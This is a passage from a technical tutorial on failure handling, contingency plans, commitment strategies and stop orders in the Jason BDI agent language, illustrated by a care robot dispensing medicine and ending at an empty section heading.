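Whichever intention the agent runs, the next step can fail. The cabinet door may jam, or the agent may reach a subgoal for which it has no usable plan. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, distinguish three causes: an action fails, a test fails, or no plan is relevant or applicable. Jason labels each failure so that the program can tell the causes apart. These are the main labels in Jason's FAQ:

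| Label | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `action_failed` | The environment reports that an action failed | The gripper slips during `take(dose)` |
| `ia_failed` | An internal action returns false or crashes | The robot's own code for reading a label crashes |
| `constraint_failed` | A condition in the plan body is false | `N < L` fails in the `reserve` plan |
| `no_relevant` | No plan has a matching trigger | Nobody wrote a plan for `!open(cabinet)` |
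| `no_applicable` | Plans match, but no context holds | The cabinet needs a key and the robot has none |

A test goal that no belief answers fails only if the agent also has no usable plan for getting the information.

Jason detects a failed action only if the environment reports the failure. To catch other failures, Hübner and colleagues suggest ending a plan with a test of its result. If the dose plan ended with `?swallowed(P)`, it would fail unless the robot believed that Ana had taken the medicine.

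### Contingency plans

When a plan for the goal `g` fails, Jason posts the event `-!g`, and the programmer can write a contingency plan for that event. Rao's original language allowed `-!g` as a trigger but gave it no meaning. Bordini and Hübner define it with two rules, where `i` is the intention that has run into trouble:

| Situation | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Action `a` fails in a plan for `+!at` | `C_A′ = C_A \ {⟨a, i⟩}`; `C_E′ = C_E ∪ {⟨−!at, i⟩}` | Stop waiting for the action and post a failure event that carries the intention |
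| No plan is applicable for `+!at` | `C_E′ = C_E ∪ {⟨−!at, i⟩}` | Post a failure event for the goal itself |

Suppose the care robot opens the cabinet and its gripper slips, so `take(dose)` fails. The rest of the plan, including `close(cabinet)`, does not run. The original program has no contingency plan, so Jason drops the intention and prints a warning on the console. The cabinet stays open, and the nurse hears nothing, because the refusal plan responds to a new goal and not to a failure. One more plan would fix both problems:

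```
-!dose(P) : true
   <- close(cabinet); .send(nurse,tell,not_given(P)).
```

The failure event joins the same queue as other events, so a backlog would keep the cabinet open longer. A custom event selection function should therefore give failure events priority.

Jason generates failure events only for goals, so if a step fails in a plan that responds to a change in beliefs, Jason drops the whole intention. The plan for falls is one of these plans, and it uses `call(nurse)` as a direct action to avoid a long wait in the queue. If that action fails, no contingency plan can handle the failure. Writing it as the subgoal `!call(nurse)` lets the programmer supply a fallback, but the event selection function must then give the subgoal priority too.

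### How a failure moves down the stack

A dose may be part of a larger job, such as a medicine round:

```
+!round(P) : true
   <- !dose(P); .send(doctor,tell,treated(P)).
```

If `dose(ana)` fails and has no contingency plan, the interpreter looks further down the stack for a goal that has one. *Multiagent Systems* (Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl, 2014) gives an example in which goal `g1` leads to `g2`, and so on to `g5`, which fails. Only `g3` has a contingency plan, so the interpreter posts `-!g3`. If no goal in the stack has a contingency plan, the interpreter drops the whole intention.

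When the contingency plan finishes, Jason removes it together with the failed plan and continues as if the agent had achieved the goal. In the example, the plan for `g2` moves on to its next step. In the medicine round, the robot closes the cabinet and then tells the doctor that it has treated Ana. (Jason's FAQ still quotes an old manual that describes an empty contingency plan as a way to make the agent try again. A programmer who relied on this would get an agent that ignores the failure and moves on.)

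To stop the round from continuing, the programmer can end the contingency plan with `.fail`, an internal action that always fails. The table shows what happens after the gripper slips, depending on which contingency plans the program contains:

| Contingency plans | Cabinet | Rest of the round |
|---|---|---|
| None | Open | Jason drops it and prints a warning |
| `-!round(P)`, which alerts the nurse | Open | The nurse gets an alert |
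| `-!dose(P)`, which closes the cabinet | Closed | The doctor gets a false report |
| Both, with `.fail` at the end of `-!dose(P)` | Closed | The nurse gets an alert and the doctor gets no report |

The last row requires version 2.5 or later, which Jason's release notes date to June 2020. In earlier versions, a failure inside a contingency plan removed the whole intention. Now the failure cascades down the stack to the next goal with a contingency plan. This also helps if the door jams while the robot is trying to close it. Older versions would have abandoned the round without alerting anyone, but the current one runs `-!round(P)`.

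Bordini and Hübner's 2010 rules describe the older behaviour. They also leave out the search down the stack, so if the failed goal has no contingency plan of its own, the agent discards the event and the intention inside it. Anyone who checked the robot against these rules would wrongly conclude that the nurse gets no alert in the second row.

In the code that Hübner committed in 2016, Jason's search stops at the first goal with a matching contingency plan, without testing the plan's context. If the context is false, the outcome depends on the `events` setting, and with `discard` the agent loses the whole intention. A contingency plan that applies only at night could therefore prevent a more general one for a goal further down from running during the day. It is safer to give every goal that has contingency plans a final one whose context is `true`.

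### Retrying without looping for ever

A contingency plan can also try the goal again:

```
-!dose(P) : true <- !dose(P).
```

Hübner and colleagues warn that this can loop if the contexts do not rule out the plan that has just failed. If the medicine packs are stuck to the shelf, the robot will reach for one, fail, and try again forever. The guarded plan remains applicable because the robot updates its count only after handing over a dose.

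The loop is much more dangerous if the robot gets false reports of failure. Suppose a sensor in its hand breaks, so that `hand(ana)` reports failure even though Ana has taken the medicine. The robot keeps fetching doses until the cabinet is empty or someone intervenes, because the count the context checks stays at 3, below the limit of 4. The version of the program that reserves a dose first would stop at the limit, because its count goes up with each attempt.

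A retry therefore needs a stopping condition, such as a limit on the number of attempts, and should apply only when the failed step is safe to repeat. Jason records which step failed, so a programmer can use the trigger `-!dose(P)[code(take(dose))]` to retry only a failed `take(dose)` and leave a failed `hand(P)` for the nurse to investigate.

Hübner and colleagues also offer a pattern that tries each plan only once. Each plan starts by adding a mental note that the agent has tried it, and its context requires that the note be absent. The published pattern removes the notes only when the agent comes to believe that it has achieved the goal. After a failed attempt in the morning, the robot would still rule out that plan in the afternoon. Hübner and colleagues expected an agent that has run out of plans to drop the goal. Under Bordini and Hübner's later rule, however, having no applicable plan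 for a goal triggers another failure event, which sets the goal again, so the agent would loop without acting.

Researchers sometimes call these retries "backtracking", a term from logic programming. When a Prolog program reaches a dead end, the interpreter returns to the last choice, discards the values it has given to variables since then, and tries another option. An agent's actions, however, change the world outside the program, and Jason cannot reverse them. Closing the cabinet is a new action that can fail too, and no action can take back medicine that Ana has swallowed. Jason also does not restore mental notes, such as the count of reserved doses.

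One reason Jason's developers give for having contingency plans is that a failed attempt can leave the world in a state that none of the original plans was written for. The programmer could write extra plans for every such state, but it may be easier to write one contingency plan that restores a state in which the original plans work.

### Languages that try the next plan automatically

Some BDI languages turn to another plan without being told to. The CAN family, a group of abstract languages for studying BDI agents, has formal rules for this. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007), in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, summarise them. In simplified form, with `B` for the agent's beliefs, the main ones are:

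| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `!e → ⟨Δ⟩` | Collect all relevant plans for the event `e`, with their contexts, in a set `Δ` |
| `⟨Δ⟩ → Pi ▷ ⟨Δ \ {ψi : Pi}⟩`, if `B ⊨ ψi` | Run a plan `Pi` whose context `ψi` holds, and keep the others in reserve |
| `P1 ▷ P2 → P2`, if `P1` cannot take a step | If the current plan is stuck, turn to the reserve |

Jason's FAQ criticises platforms that list the applicable plans once, at the start, because the agent may later try a plan whose context no longer holds. These rules avoid that problem by keeping all the relevant plans and testing each context when the agent is about to choose. For an ordinary goal, they also ensure that the agent tries each plan at most once.

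If the care robot followed these rules, it would switch to the refusal plan when its gripper slipped. The nurse would get a message, but a misleading one, and the cabinet would stay open. If the program also contained the pain plan and `hand(ana)` falsely reported failure, the robot would try the guarded plan next and give Ana a second dose. It would then have no dose plans left, which would limit the harm, but under Jason's default she would have received only one dose.

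Jason's default is safer when repeating an action could do harm and someone will notice that the agent has stopped. If giving up is more dangerous than trying again, and the attempts do not interfere with each other, CAN's default is safer. For example, a robot that cannot reach the nurse over the network should try the pager and then sound an alarm, even if the programmer forgot to write a contingency plan.

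An agent can also persist with the wrong goal. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe a thirsty agent that goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds only bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching its thirst, while an agent in earlier CAN languages may wait indefinitely for soda. Their language, CANPLAN2, lets the agent give up on soda and buy water instead. The agent switches approaches only if another can proceed, and it looks for alternatives to the lowest subgoal first, which preserves as much of its earlier work as possible.

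This avoids needless restarts, but it does not undo what the failed plan has already done. If no alternative is available, a CANPLAN2 agent that is trying to reach a state of the world, rather than carry out a procedure, keeps the goal and waits. A robot whose failed plan had opened a cabinet could therefore wait with the cabinet still open.

### Cleaning up after a deliberate stop

An agent may also have to stop a task that is going well, for instance because the nurse cancels a request. Thangarajah and colleagues distinguish this from failure. After a failure, someone may still need the result, so trying again can make sense. After a cancellation, nobody needs it. They propose giving each plan an optional abort-method, a piece of program that cleans up when the agent stops the plan on purpose. They write a plan with both kinds of clean-up as:

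```
e : c <- FAb(P, PF, PA)
```

The agent runs `P` in response to event `e` if the context `c` holds. If `P` fails, it runs `PF`, and if it has to abort `P`, it runs `PA`.

For example, a software assistant is helping an employee, Alice, submit a conference paper. After it has reserved a paper number and asked her manager for permission to publish, Alice learns that she can't attend. If the assistant simply stopped, the number would remain in use and the manager might spend time on a pointless request. Abort-methods, which clean up when a task is dropped, cancel the reservation and the request.

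When a subtask fails, the failure passes up to the task that needed it. To abort a plan, the agent first aborts the subtasks in progress and waits for their clean-up to finish. It then runs the plan's own abort-method and reports the plan's failure to the parent task. If the agent is aborting the whole task, it does not try another plan.

In Jason, a programmer can get some of this with `.fail_goal`. According to Jason's reference page, it posts the event `-!dose(ana)`. That event triggers the contingency plan that closes the cabinet. But if that plan also retries the goal, the robot will start again after being ordered to stop. Using separate methods for failure and abort avoids this.

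Parallel branches complicate the clean-up, because when one branch fails the agent has to abort the other. Alice's assistant asks for permission while tracking her progress on the paper. If she finds a fatal flaw and the tracking task fails, the assistant also has to withdraw the request for permission. Thangarajah and colleagues give each part of the program that may need to abort an identifier, `v`, which includes the identifiers of the parts above it. The agent can then work out when to start cleaning up:

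```
san(v) = sa(v) ∧ nac(v)
```

Here `sa(v)` means that the agent should abort `v` or something above it, and `nac(v)` means that nothing below `v` is still active. `san(v)`, "should abort now", holds only when both are true. Without `nac(v)`, the agent could drop a parent task while its subtasks were still cleaning up, leaving their clean-up unfinished.

Jason has no such protection. Suppose the robot fetches medicine and water at the same time, with `!dose(P) |&| !fetch(water)`, and the tap is broken. According to Jason's guide to concurrency, if the water branch has no contingency plan, its failure makes Jason drop the medicine branch and handle the failure in the goal that contains both. Hübner's 2016 code uses the routine for discarding an intention to drop the medicine branch, and that routine posts no failure event. The robot may therefore leave the cabinet open even though the program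 contains a correct `-!dose(P)` plan. The programmer has to repeat the clean-up in the contingency plan for the larger goal, and allow for the possibility that the robot is already holding a dose.

Thangarajah and colleagues assume that abort-methods always finish and never fail. If one does fail, the agent just stops running it, so a jammed door would still leave the cabinet open. They support the design with formal rules and a worked example. The follow-up paper, *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015), adds a prototype and methods for pausing a task, but does not prove that the clean-up always runs in the right order.

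Harland and colleagues also accept that an agent should sometimes stop without cleaning up, such as in an emergency. If a patient falls while the robot is at the cabinet, closing the door first delays help by three seconds, but leaving it open gives anyone nearby access to the medicine. When a shield forces an intention to fail, the programmer likewise has to choose whether the agent cleans up before stopping.

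## When should the agent give up a goal?

A robot that tries again after every failure needs a rule for when to stop. The rule also has to cover tasks that are going well but that nobody wants any more. BDI researchers call such a rule a commitment strategy. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three, which differ in what allows the agent to drop an intention. In the table's examples, the care robot intends Ana to have her medicine:

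| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | The robot keeps trying even if it knows that the medicine has run out for good |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that it can | The robot stops if the medicine has run out, but not if the doctor cancels the prescription |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | The robot stops in both cases |

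An open-minded agent also stops when success is impossible because, in this logic, an agent can only have goals that it believes achievable. The formula for single-minded commitment is:

```
INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) →
   inevitable( INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)) )
```

Here `φ` is the intended outcome, `◇` means "eventually" and `U` means "until". The operator `inevitable` means "in every possible future" and `optional` means "in at least one". An agent that intends `φ` keeps the intention until it believes `φ`, or until it no longer believes that any future leads to `φ`. Removing the last condition gives blind commitment. Replacing `BEL` with `GOAL` in that condition gives open-minded commitment.

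Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, but their proof assumes that every intention ends at some point. The conclusion follows directly from this assumption, because a blindly committed agent can only end an intention by believing that it has succeeded. The assumption rules out the robot that reaches for a stuck pack forever. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the result holds even if the agent never acts on its intentions. To conclude that the agent really succeeds, they also have to assume that its beliefs are true.

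Real systems use different strategies. Rao and Georgeff describe the landing sequencer in OASIS as single-minded. Agents written in GOAL are blindly committed by default.

### The persistent goal

A year before Rao and Georgeff's paper, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, had built a rule for dropping goals into the definition of a goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate their definition of a persistent goal. With `U` as above, and `G` for the agent's choice that `φ` should be true later, it amounts to:

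```
P-GOAL(φ) ≡ BEL(¬φ) ∧ G ∧ ( G U (BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ)) )
```

The symbol `□` means "always". The agent believes that `φ` is false now and has chosen that it should be true later. Before it gives up that choice, it must come to believe either that `φ` is true or that `φ` will never be true. Cohen and Levesque also define a relativised version, which the agent may drop when another stated condition holds, such as when it no longer has its reason for the goal.

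A persistent goal is close to single-minded commitment, but the two differ when the agent is unsure whether it can succeed. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether there is any medicine left. A single-minded robot may give up because it no longer believes it can succeed, while a robot with a persistent goal must carry on because it doesn't believe success is impossible. A Jason programmer makes the same choice when using either `not possible(G)` or `~possible(G)` as the condition for dropping a goal.

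Creel and colleagues discuss several objections that Singh raised in 1992. One, similar to the problem with Rao and Georgeff's proof, is that Cohen and Levesque's assumptions imply that some goals will come true even if the agent does nothing about them. Another is that their theory doesn't allow an agent to intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal has to be something the agent believes false, so an agent that has just rung an alarm cannot have the persistent goal of having just rung it. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to an expected outcome. The second ring is for the people within earshot now, so it has a different purpose from the first.

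### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

These definitions specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not how often it should consider doing so. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this question in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, using a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear. The agent scores points by reaching holes. A bold agent finishes its plan before it reconsiders, and a cautious one reconsiders at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and measured effectiveness, which is the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

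Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because bold agents kept heading for holes that had disappeared and missed new holes nearby.

In both cases the designer had fixed the agent's policy in advance. Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide at each step whether to reconsider. Their method treats deliberation as one more action, whose value is the expected improvement in what the agent does next, minus the cost of the time it takes. In the Tileworld, they reduced this to a simple comparison. The agent reconsiders if:

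```
average distance / expected new holes < distance to current hole
```

The average distance is the mean distance from the agent to all the squares on the grid, and the expected new holes are those likely to have appeared since the agent last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is 12 squares and the agent's current hole is 6 squares away. If the agent expects one new hole, it carries on, because 12 / 1 = 12, which is more than 6. If it expects three, it reconsiders, because 12 / 3 = 4, which is less than 6.

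Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each, and making a plan took 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the rate of change reached about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80, and the cautious agent did better after that. The adaptive agent beat both at every rate.

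The advantage shrank as planning became slower. When planning took four steps, the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves. Slower planning harmed the cautious agent's performance most, because that agent replanned after every move. The adaptive agent became less committed as the world changed faster and, more surprisingly, as planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge attribute the second effect to slow plans going out of date sooner, since more can change while the agent is making them.

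The adaptive agent had an advantage because Schut and Wooldridge told it how often holes appear, and this rate stayed the same throughout. Cariani (2024), in *Intention reconsideration in artificial agents*, objects that existing principles for reconsidering intentions are either too specific to one task or need too much computation. The first objection applies to the comparison of distances, which is specific to the Tileworld. The comparison also doesn't account for whether the current hole still exists, so the agent can keep walking towards one that has vanished.

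A bigger limitation for safety is that an agent in the Tileworld loses only time and points when it abandons a goal. A care robot that keeps a goal too long may give Ana a medicine that her doctor cancelled ten minutes ago, while one that drops goals too easily may leave the medicine cabinet open whenever someone calls. A busy ward changes quickly, which in the Tileworld would favour reconsidering often, but every abandoned task on the ward may need cleaning up. A designer could let the robot reconsider freely before it opens the cabinet, and after that only for reasons serious enough to justify the clean-up.

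### Writing commitment strategies as Jason plans

Plain AgentSpeak follows none of these strategies, because a procedural goal ends when its plan ends. If someone has moved Ana's bed, the robot may finish its plan for reaching the bed without getting there. The robot may also continue a plan after its goal has been met, which can be more dangerous. If a nurse gives Ana her medicine while the robot is at the cabinet, the robot's plan continues and Ana gets a second dose.

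Hübner and colleagues show how to write declarative goals, which the agent counts as achieved only when it believes that the intended state holds. They do this without changing the language, using templates that they call plan patterns. The program below applies their pattern for open-minded commitment to the goal of being at a patient's bed. It uses the current names of Jason's internal actions:

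```
+!at(P) : at(P) <- true.                          // 1
+!at(P) : charge(B) & B > 0.2 <- go(P); ?at(P).   // 2
+!at(P) : true <- !at(P).                         // 3
-!at(P) : true <- !at(P).                         // 4
+at(P) : true <- .succeed_goal(at(P)).            // 5
+closed(P) : true <- .fail_goal(at(P)).           // 6
-called(P) : true <- .succeed_goal(at(P)).        // 7
```

Plan 1 covers the case where the robot has already arrived, and does nothing. Only plan 2 moves the robot, and its final test makes the plan fail if the robot has not arrived. Plans 3 and 4 keep the goal when no other plan applies or an attempt fails, and plan 5 ends the goal as soon as the robot believes it has arrived. These five plans make the robot blindly committed. Adding plan 6, which ends the goal if staff close the patient's room, makes the robot single-minded. Also adding plan 7, which ends the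 goal when the patient no longer wants the robot, makes it open-minded. Adding plan 7 but not plan 6 to the first five gives relativised commitment.

These patterns are easy to get wrong. Hübner and colleagues' definition requires the equivalent of plan 5, but their own worked example of a robot fetching beer leaves it out.

Plans 6 and 7 also respond to *changes* in belief. If staff closed Ana's room before the request arrived, the event `+closed(ana)` has already happened, so plan 6 never ends the new goal and the robot keeps trying to get in. The programmer can prevent this by adding `not closed(P)` to the contexts of plans 2, 3 and 4. Another contingency plan, `-!at(P) : closed(P) <- .fail`, then passes the failure on to any larger task that needed the goal.

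Persistence is also dangerous when repeating an action can do harm. The robot with the broken hand sensor kept fetching doses because it never registered a success, so it was in effect blindly committed. Making its goal declarative would not help, because the test at the end of the plan would use the same faulty information.

Jason's page of programming patterns includes a version of the persistent goal that cites Cohen and Levesque. This version adds a plan that does nothing if the agent already has an intention for the same goal, so that a repeated request does not start a second attempt.

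### Goals that the agent has to maintain

Hübner and colleagues' pattern for maintenance goals uses the plan `-g <- !g` to restore the condition when it is lost, along with a commitment strategy, normally blind commitment. The agent initially assumes that the condition holds.

One example is a robot that looks after a museum. When its battery falls below 20%, the robot drops the belief `battery_charged`, which triggers the goal of charging. It regains the belief only at 100%, so it keeps charging after the battery passes 20%. At night it has the goal `patrol`, which it can never achieve because nothing adds the belief `patrol`. The goal ends at dawn, when the robot stops believing that it is night. By day the robot cleans up waste, and it drops a cleaning goal if the waste disappears or night falls.

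The robot should also pause its cleaning while it charges. The published program does this with two plans:

```
+battery_charged : true <- .suspend(clean(X,Y)).
-battery_charged : true <- .resume(clean(X,Y)).
```

These are the wrong way round, so the robot would stop cleaning when its battery was full and start again when it was nearly empty. Each plan looks reasonable on its own, so a reader has to work out what the belief means at each moment to find the mistake.

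### Which internal actions skip the clean-up?

Jason has several internal actions for ending a goal. Slides from the University of Liverpool describe what each removes. The table applies them to the medicine round, in which `round(ana)` sets the subgoal `dose(ana)` and then tells the doctor that the robot has treated Ana. The robot has just opened the cabinet:

| Action | Effect | Result on the round |
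|---|---|---|
| `.drop_desire(dose(ana))` | Removes the goal from all events and intentions | The cabinet stays open and the round ends |
| `.drop_intention(dose(ana))` | Removes the goal from all intentions | The same, but a second request still in the queue will start later |
| `.succeed_goal(dose(ana))` | Ends the goal as if the agent had achieved it | The cabinet stays open and the doctor gets a false report |
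| `.fail_goal(dose(ana))` | Ends the goal as a failure and posts a failure event | A contingency plan runs, if there is a suitable one |

Only `.fail_goal` triggers a contingency plan, and it may not be the plan the programmer expects. According to the Liverpool slides and to Hübner and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the action, the failure event is for the goal whose plan required the abandoned one. Abandoning `dose(ana)` would then post `-!round(ana)`, so a clean-up plan written for `-!dose(ana)` would not run. Jason's *fail_goal* reference page gives an example in which failing `go(1,3)` posts `-!go(1,3)`. The two descriptions are compatible if no other goal's plan required `go(1,3)`. A programmer should therefore put the clean-up in the contingency plans for both `dose` and `round`, and test what happens in each case.

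The open-minded robot has a problem when the goal is top-level. If the nurse's software directly requests `at(ana)` and plan 6 then fails that goal, the failure event triggers plan 4, which sets the goal again. Plan 6 was supposed to stop the robot from trying to enter a closed room, but here it would cause the robot to keep trying. Adding `not closed(P)` to plan 4, as suggested above, fixes this too.

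Plan 7 has a different weakness. Hübner and colleagues count a goal as achieved when the reason for it disappears. That is harmless if the robot was only going to fetch a beer that its owner no longer wants. But if a programmer used the same pattern for `dose(ana)`, a cancelled prescription would count as a dose given, and the robot would tell the doctor that it had treated Ana. When later steps depend on the result, the programmer should end the goal with `.fail_goal` instead.

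### Attaching stopping conditions and reactions to goals

In these patterns, the plans for pursuing a goal and the plans for dropping it are separate entries in the plan library. Rafael Bordini, Jomi Hübner, Rem Collier and Alessandro Ricci propose keeping them together in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, the full version of a paper that appeared as an extended abstract in 2020. In their model, a plan has this form:

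```
p = ⟨t, fc, fg, h, pr1, ..., prn⟩
```

As in Jason, `t` is the trigger, `fc` the context and `h` the body. The new parts are `fg`, the goal condition, and `pr1` to `prn`, the plans and reactive rules nested inside the plan. The trigger must be a goal, so every intention has an explicit purpose.

The agent has achieved the goal when the goal condition follows from its beliefs. At the start of every reasoning cycle, the interpreter checks this condition for each plan in each intention. It starts from the bottom of the stack, because achieving a goal there makes everything above it unnecessary. It also checks the condition before starting a plan. If a nurse has given Ana her medicine, the robot drops its own dose plan in the cycle after it learns this, without needing an equivalent of plan 5.

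But the published algorithm removes the plan, so its remaining steps do not run. If the robot has opened the cabinet by then, the cabinet stays open, just as with `.succeed_goal`. The goal condition covers only success, so the programmer still has to write rules for impossible and unwanted goals.

A reactive rule is active only while the agent is pursuing the goal that contains it, which stops the agent from reacting on behalf of a goal it has dropped. But the model has no reactive rules outside goals, so an idle care robot would ignore a fall. The programmer would have to give the robot a permanent goal, such as keeping patients safe, and put the rule for falls there. If the programmer put the rule inside the dose plan instead, a robot handling two requests would respond to the same fall twice.

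Plans inside a goal also take priority over plans outside it. In the paper's example, a general program for working through a list keeps the plan for handling each item outside its main plan, so that other programs can supply their own version. A programmer could instead protect the dose limit by putting the guarded `dispense` plan inside the `dose` plan. A `dispense` plan added elsewhere could not then override it, though a new plan for `dose` itself could still bypass the limit.

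Bordini and colleagues added the model to Jason and to ASTRA, another AgentSpeak platform. They tested it on a protocol in which one agent announces a task, collects bids from eleven others and awards a contract. The goal of collecting bids ended when all eleven agents had answered or after four seconds. The extended Jason was faster than ordinary Jason, and its running time grew linearly with the number of contracts that the agents negotiated at once.

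The ordinary agent was slower partly because it spent time considering plans for early bids before it had finished announcing the task, and because it had to search its intentions to avoid awarding the same contract twice. Bordini and colleagues acknowledge that the gain could be specific to this application. The ASTRA result is stronger evidence, because the two ASTRA programs were almost identical and the extended version was again faster. None of these tests measured whether programmers make fewer mistakes with the new model, which matters more for safety than speed does.

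### What an order to stop requires

A Jason agent does not stop a task just because someone asks it to. Someone has to write a plan for the order, such as this one:

```
+stop[source(nurse)] : true
   <- .drop_desire(dose(_)); !secure(cabinet);
      .send(nurse,tell,stopped).
```

When the nurse sends a `tell` message containing `stop`, the robot drops all its dose goals, including requests still in the queue. It then makes the cabinet safe and reports back. Because `.drop_desire` posts no failure event, dropping the goals cannot trigger a contingency plan that retries the dose. The stopping plan includes the clean-up instead, and the programmer still has to write plans for `secure(cabinet)` that cover the case where the robot is holding a dose.

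The order to stop can be slow to take effect, because it goes through the same queues as any other message. If the robot is running an `atomic` plan, the stopping plan cannot run until the atomic plan finishes, which took 41 seconds in the earlier example. The programmer therefore has to give the order priority in both the event and intention selection functions, and keep atomic plans short.

The internal actions also change only the interpreter's records, so they do not stop a motor that is already moving. If the robot drops the goal while reaching into the cabinet, no intention is left waiting for the arm to finish, and the clean-up plan could close the door on the arm. The plan for `secure(cabinet)` should therefore begin with an action that stops the arm.

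The robot can adopt a goal again after dropping it, if another plan sets the goal or someone repeats the request. The programmer can block this by adding `not stop[source(nurse)]` to the context of every plan that can lead to a dose. The block lasts until the nurse withdraws the message. Other agents keep pursuing any goals the robot has passed to them, unless the stopping plan sends them an `unachieve` message and they act on it.

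The programmer also has to decide whose orders the robot obeys. With this plan, it obeys only the nurse, so a visitor who sees it about to give Ana the wrong medicine cannot stop it. If the robot obeyed everyone, a stranger could keep patients from getting their medicine. One compromise is to let anyone pause the robot briefly but only staff cancel the task.

A programmer can pause a goal with `.suspend`, which stops every intention for that goal, according to Jason's *Class suspend* reference page. After `.resume`, each intention continues from its next step without testing the plan's context again. Suppose Ana has had three doses and the nurse pauses the robot while it is bringing her the fourth. Another member of staff gives Ana her fourth dose by hand and updates the robot's count. When the robot resumes, it gives her a fifth dose. After a long pause, it is safer to drop the goal, clean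 up and set the goal again, so that the robot checks the limit before it goes back to the cabinet.

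## Can an agent's purposes be read from its intentions?

An order to stop that uses `.drop_desire(dose(_))` works only if the interpreter can tell which of the robot's intentions are for a dose. Bordini and Hübner supply the definitions for this. They begin with a function, `agls`, that collects the achievement goals in an intention:

```
agls(empty stack) = {}
agls(i[p]) = {at} ∪ agls(i)    if the trigger of p is +!at
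agls(i[p]) = agls(i)           otherwise
```

Here `i[p]` is a stack with the plan `p` on top of `i`. The function goes down the stack and notes the goal of every plan that responds to one. The definitions of intending and desiring something, `φ`, are then:

```
Int(φ)  if and only if  φ is in agls(i) for some intention i that is
                        in C_I, in an event in C_E or in an action in C_A
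Des(φ)  if and only if  ⟨+!φ, i⟩ is in C_E for some i, or Int(φ)
```

The agent intends `φ` if one of its stacks contains a plan for `φ`, even if that stack is waiting for an action to finish or for a plan for its next subgoal. It desires `φ` if it intends `φ`, or if the goal is still among the events and has no plan yet. The table applies this to the cycle-by-cycle example, in which the robot opens the cabinet as a subgoal:

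| Moment | The robot intends | The robot desires but does not yet intend |
|---|---|---|
| It has just read the nurse's request | Nothing | `dose(ana)` |
| End of cycle 1 | `dose(ana)` | `open(cabinet)` |
| End of cycle 3, while the door moves | `dose(ana)` and `open(cabinet)` | Nothing |
| End of cycle 5, with the dose in its hand | `dose(ana)` | Nothing |
| End of cycle 9 | Nothing | Nothing |

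A plan can test for these conditions with `.desire(G)` and `.intend(G)`, the test the queued singleton used. Bordini and Hübner remark that their rules make it easy to prove that `.desire(G)` fails in the cycle straight after `.drop_desire(G)`. But their rules leave out messages. If the nurse's software repeats the request and the robot reads it at the start of that cycle, the robot desires the dose again.

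Leaving out messages also affects the definition of intention. In the 2007 rules, an intention waiting for a reply is kept in a separate set, `SI`, which `Int` does not cover. If the robot stops halfway through a dose to ask the nurse a question, by the published definition it no longer intends to give the dose, and the formal rule for `.drop_desire` would not remove that intention. Anyone who wants to prove that an order to stop works has to add `SI` to the definition first.

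### What the name of a goal does not tell

`dose(ana)` is a name that a programmer chose. If the plan for `dose(P)` only opened the cabinet, the robot would still intend `dose(ana)` while running that plan.

The goal's name also doesn't show whether the robot believes the work is done. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent that intends something believes it is currently false. A Jason agent can intend `at(ana)` while believing `at(ana)`, because a procedural goal lasts until its plan ends. Because `agls` returns a set, two requests for Ana's medicine look the same as one. Checking `.intend(dose(ana))` shows that a dose is in progress, but not that two are.

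During clean-up, a robot can still count as intending a goal it has given up on. When `take(dose)` fails, Jason puts the contingency plan for `-!dose(ana)` on top of the failed plan, which stays in the stack. Under the definition, the contingency plan's trigger doesn't count as an intended goal but the failed plan's does, so the robot "intends" `dose(ana)` while it is closing the cabinet. Ordering it to drop all dose goals at that moment also removes the clean-up, which is another reason for the stopping plan to secure the cabinet itself.

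### Watching intentions change

Jason has a graphical tool called the mind inspector, which displays an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions as they change. Jason's FAQ, parts of which predate version 3.2, describes two ways to use it. In debug mode, the agents stop after each reasoning cycle until the user clicks a button. Alternatively, the programmer adds a setting to the project file, such as one of these:

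| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `mindinspector="gui(cycle,html)"` | Shows the current state on screen and updates it every cycle |
| `mindinspector="gui(2000,html)"` | Updates the screen every 2,000 milliseconds instead |
| `mindinspector="web(cycle,html,history)"` | Shows past states in a browser |
| `mindinspector="file(cycle,xml,log)"` | Saves each state as a file in the directory `log` |

The history matters for an investigation because Jason deletes an intention when it finishes. By the next morning, the robot's current state may contain nothing about Ana's fourth dose except `given(4)`. At the default level, the console output lists only actions and messages, so it doesn't show the deleted intention either.

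The tool can also miss steps if it samples too rarely. If a cycle takes a tenth of a second, the four steps of the `reserve` plan can start and finish between two samples taken two seconds apart. Debug mode catches every cycle, but it makes all the agents wait for one another, which they do not do by default. An error that depends on one agent's message arriving at a particular moment may therefore not occur in debug mode.

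### Explaining an action from the stack

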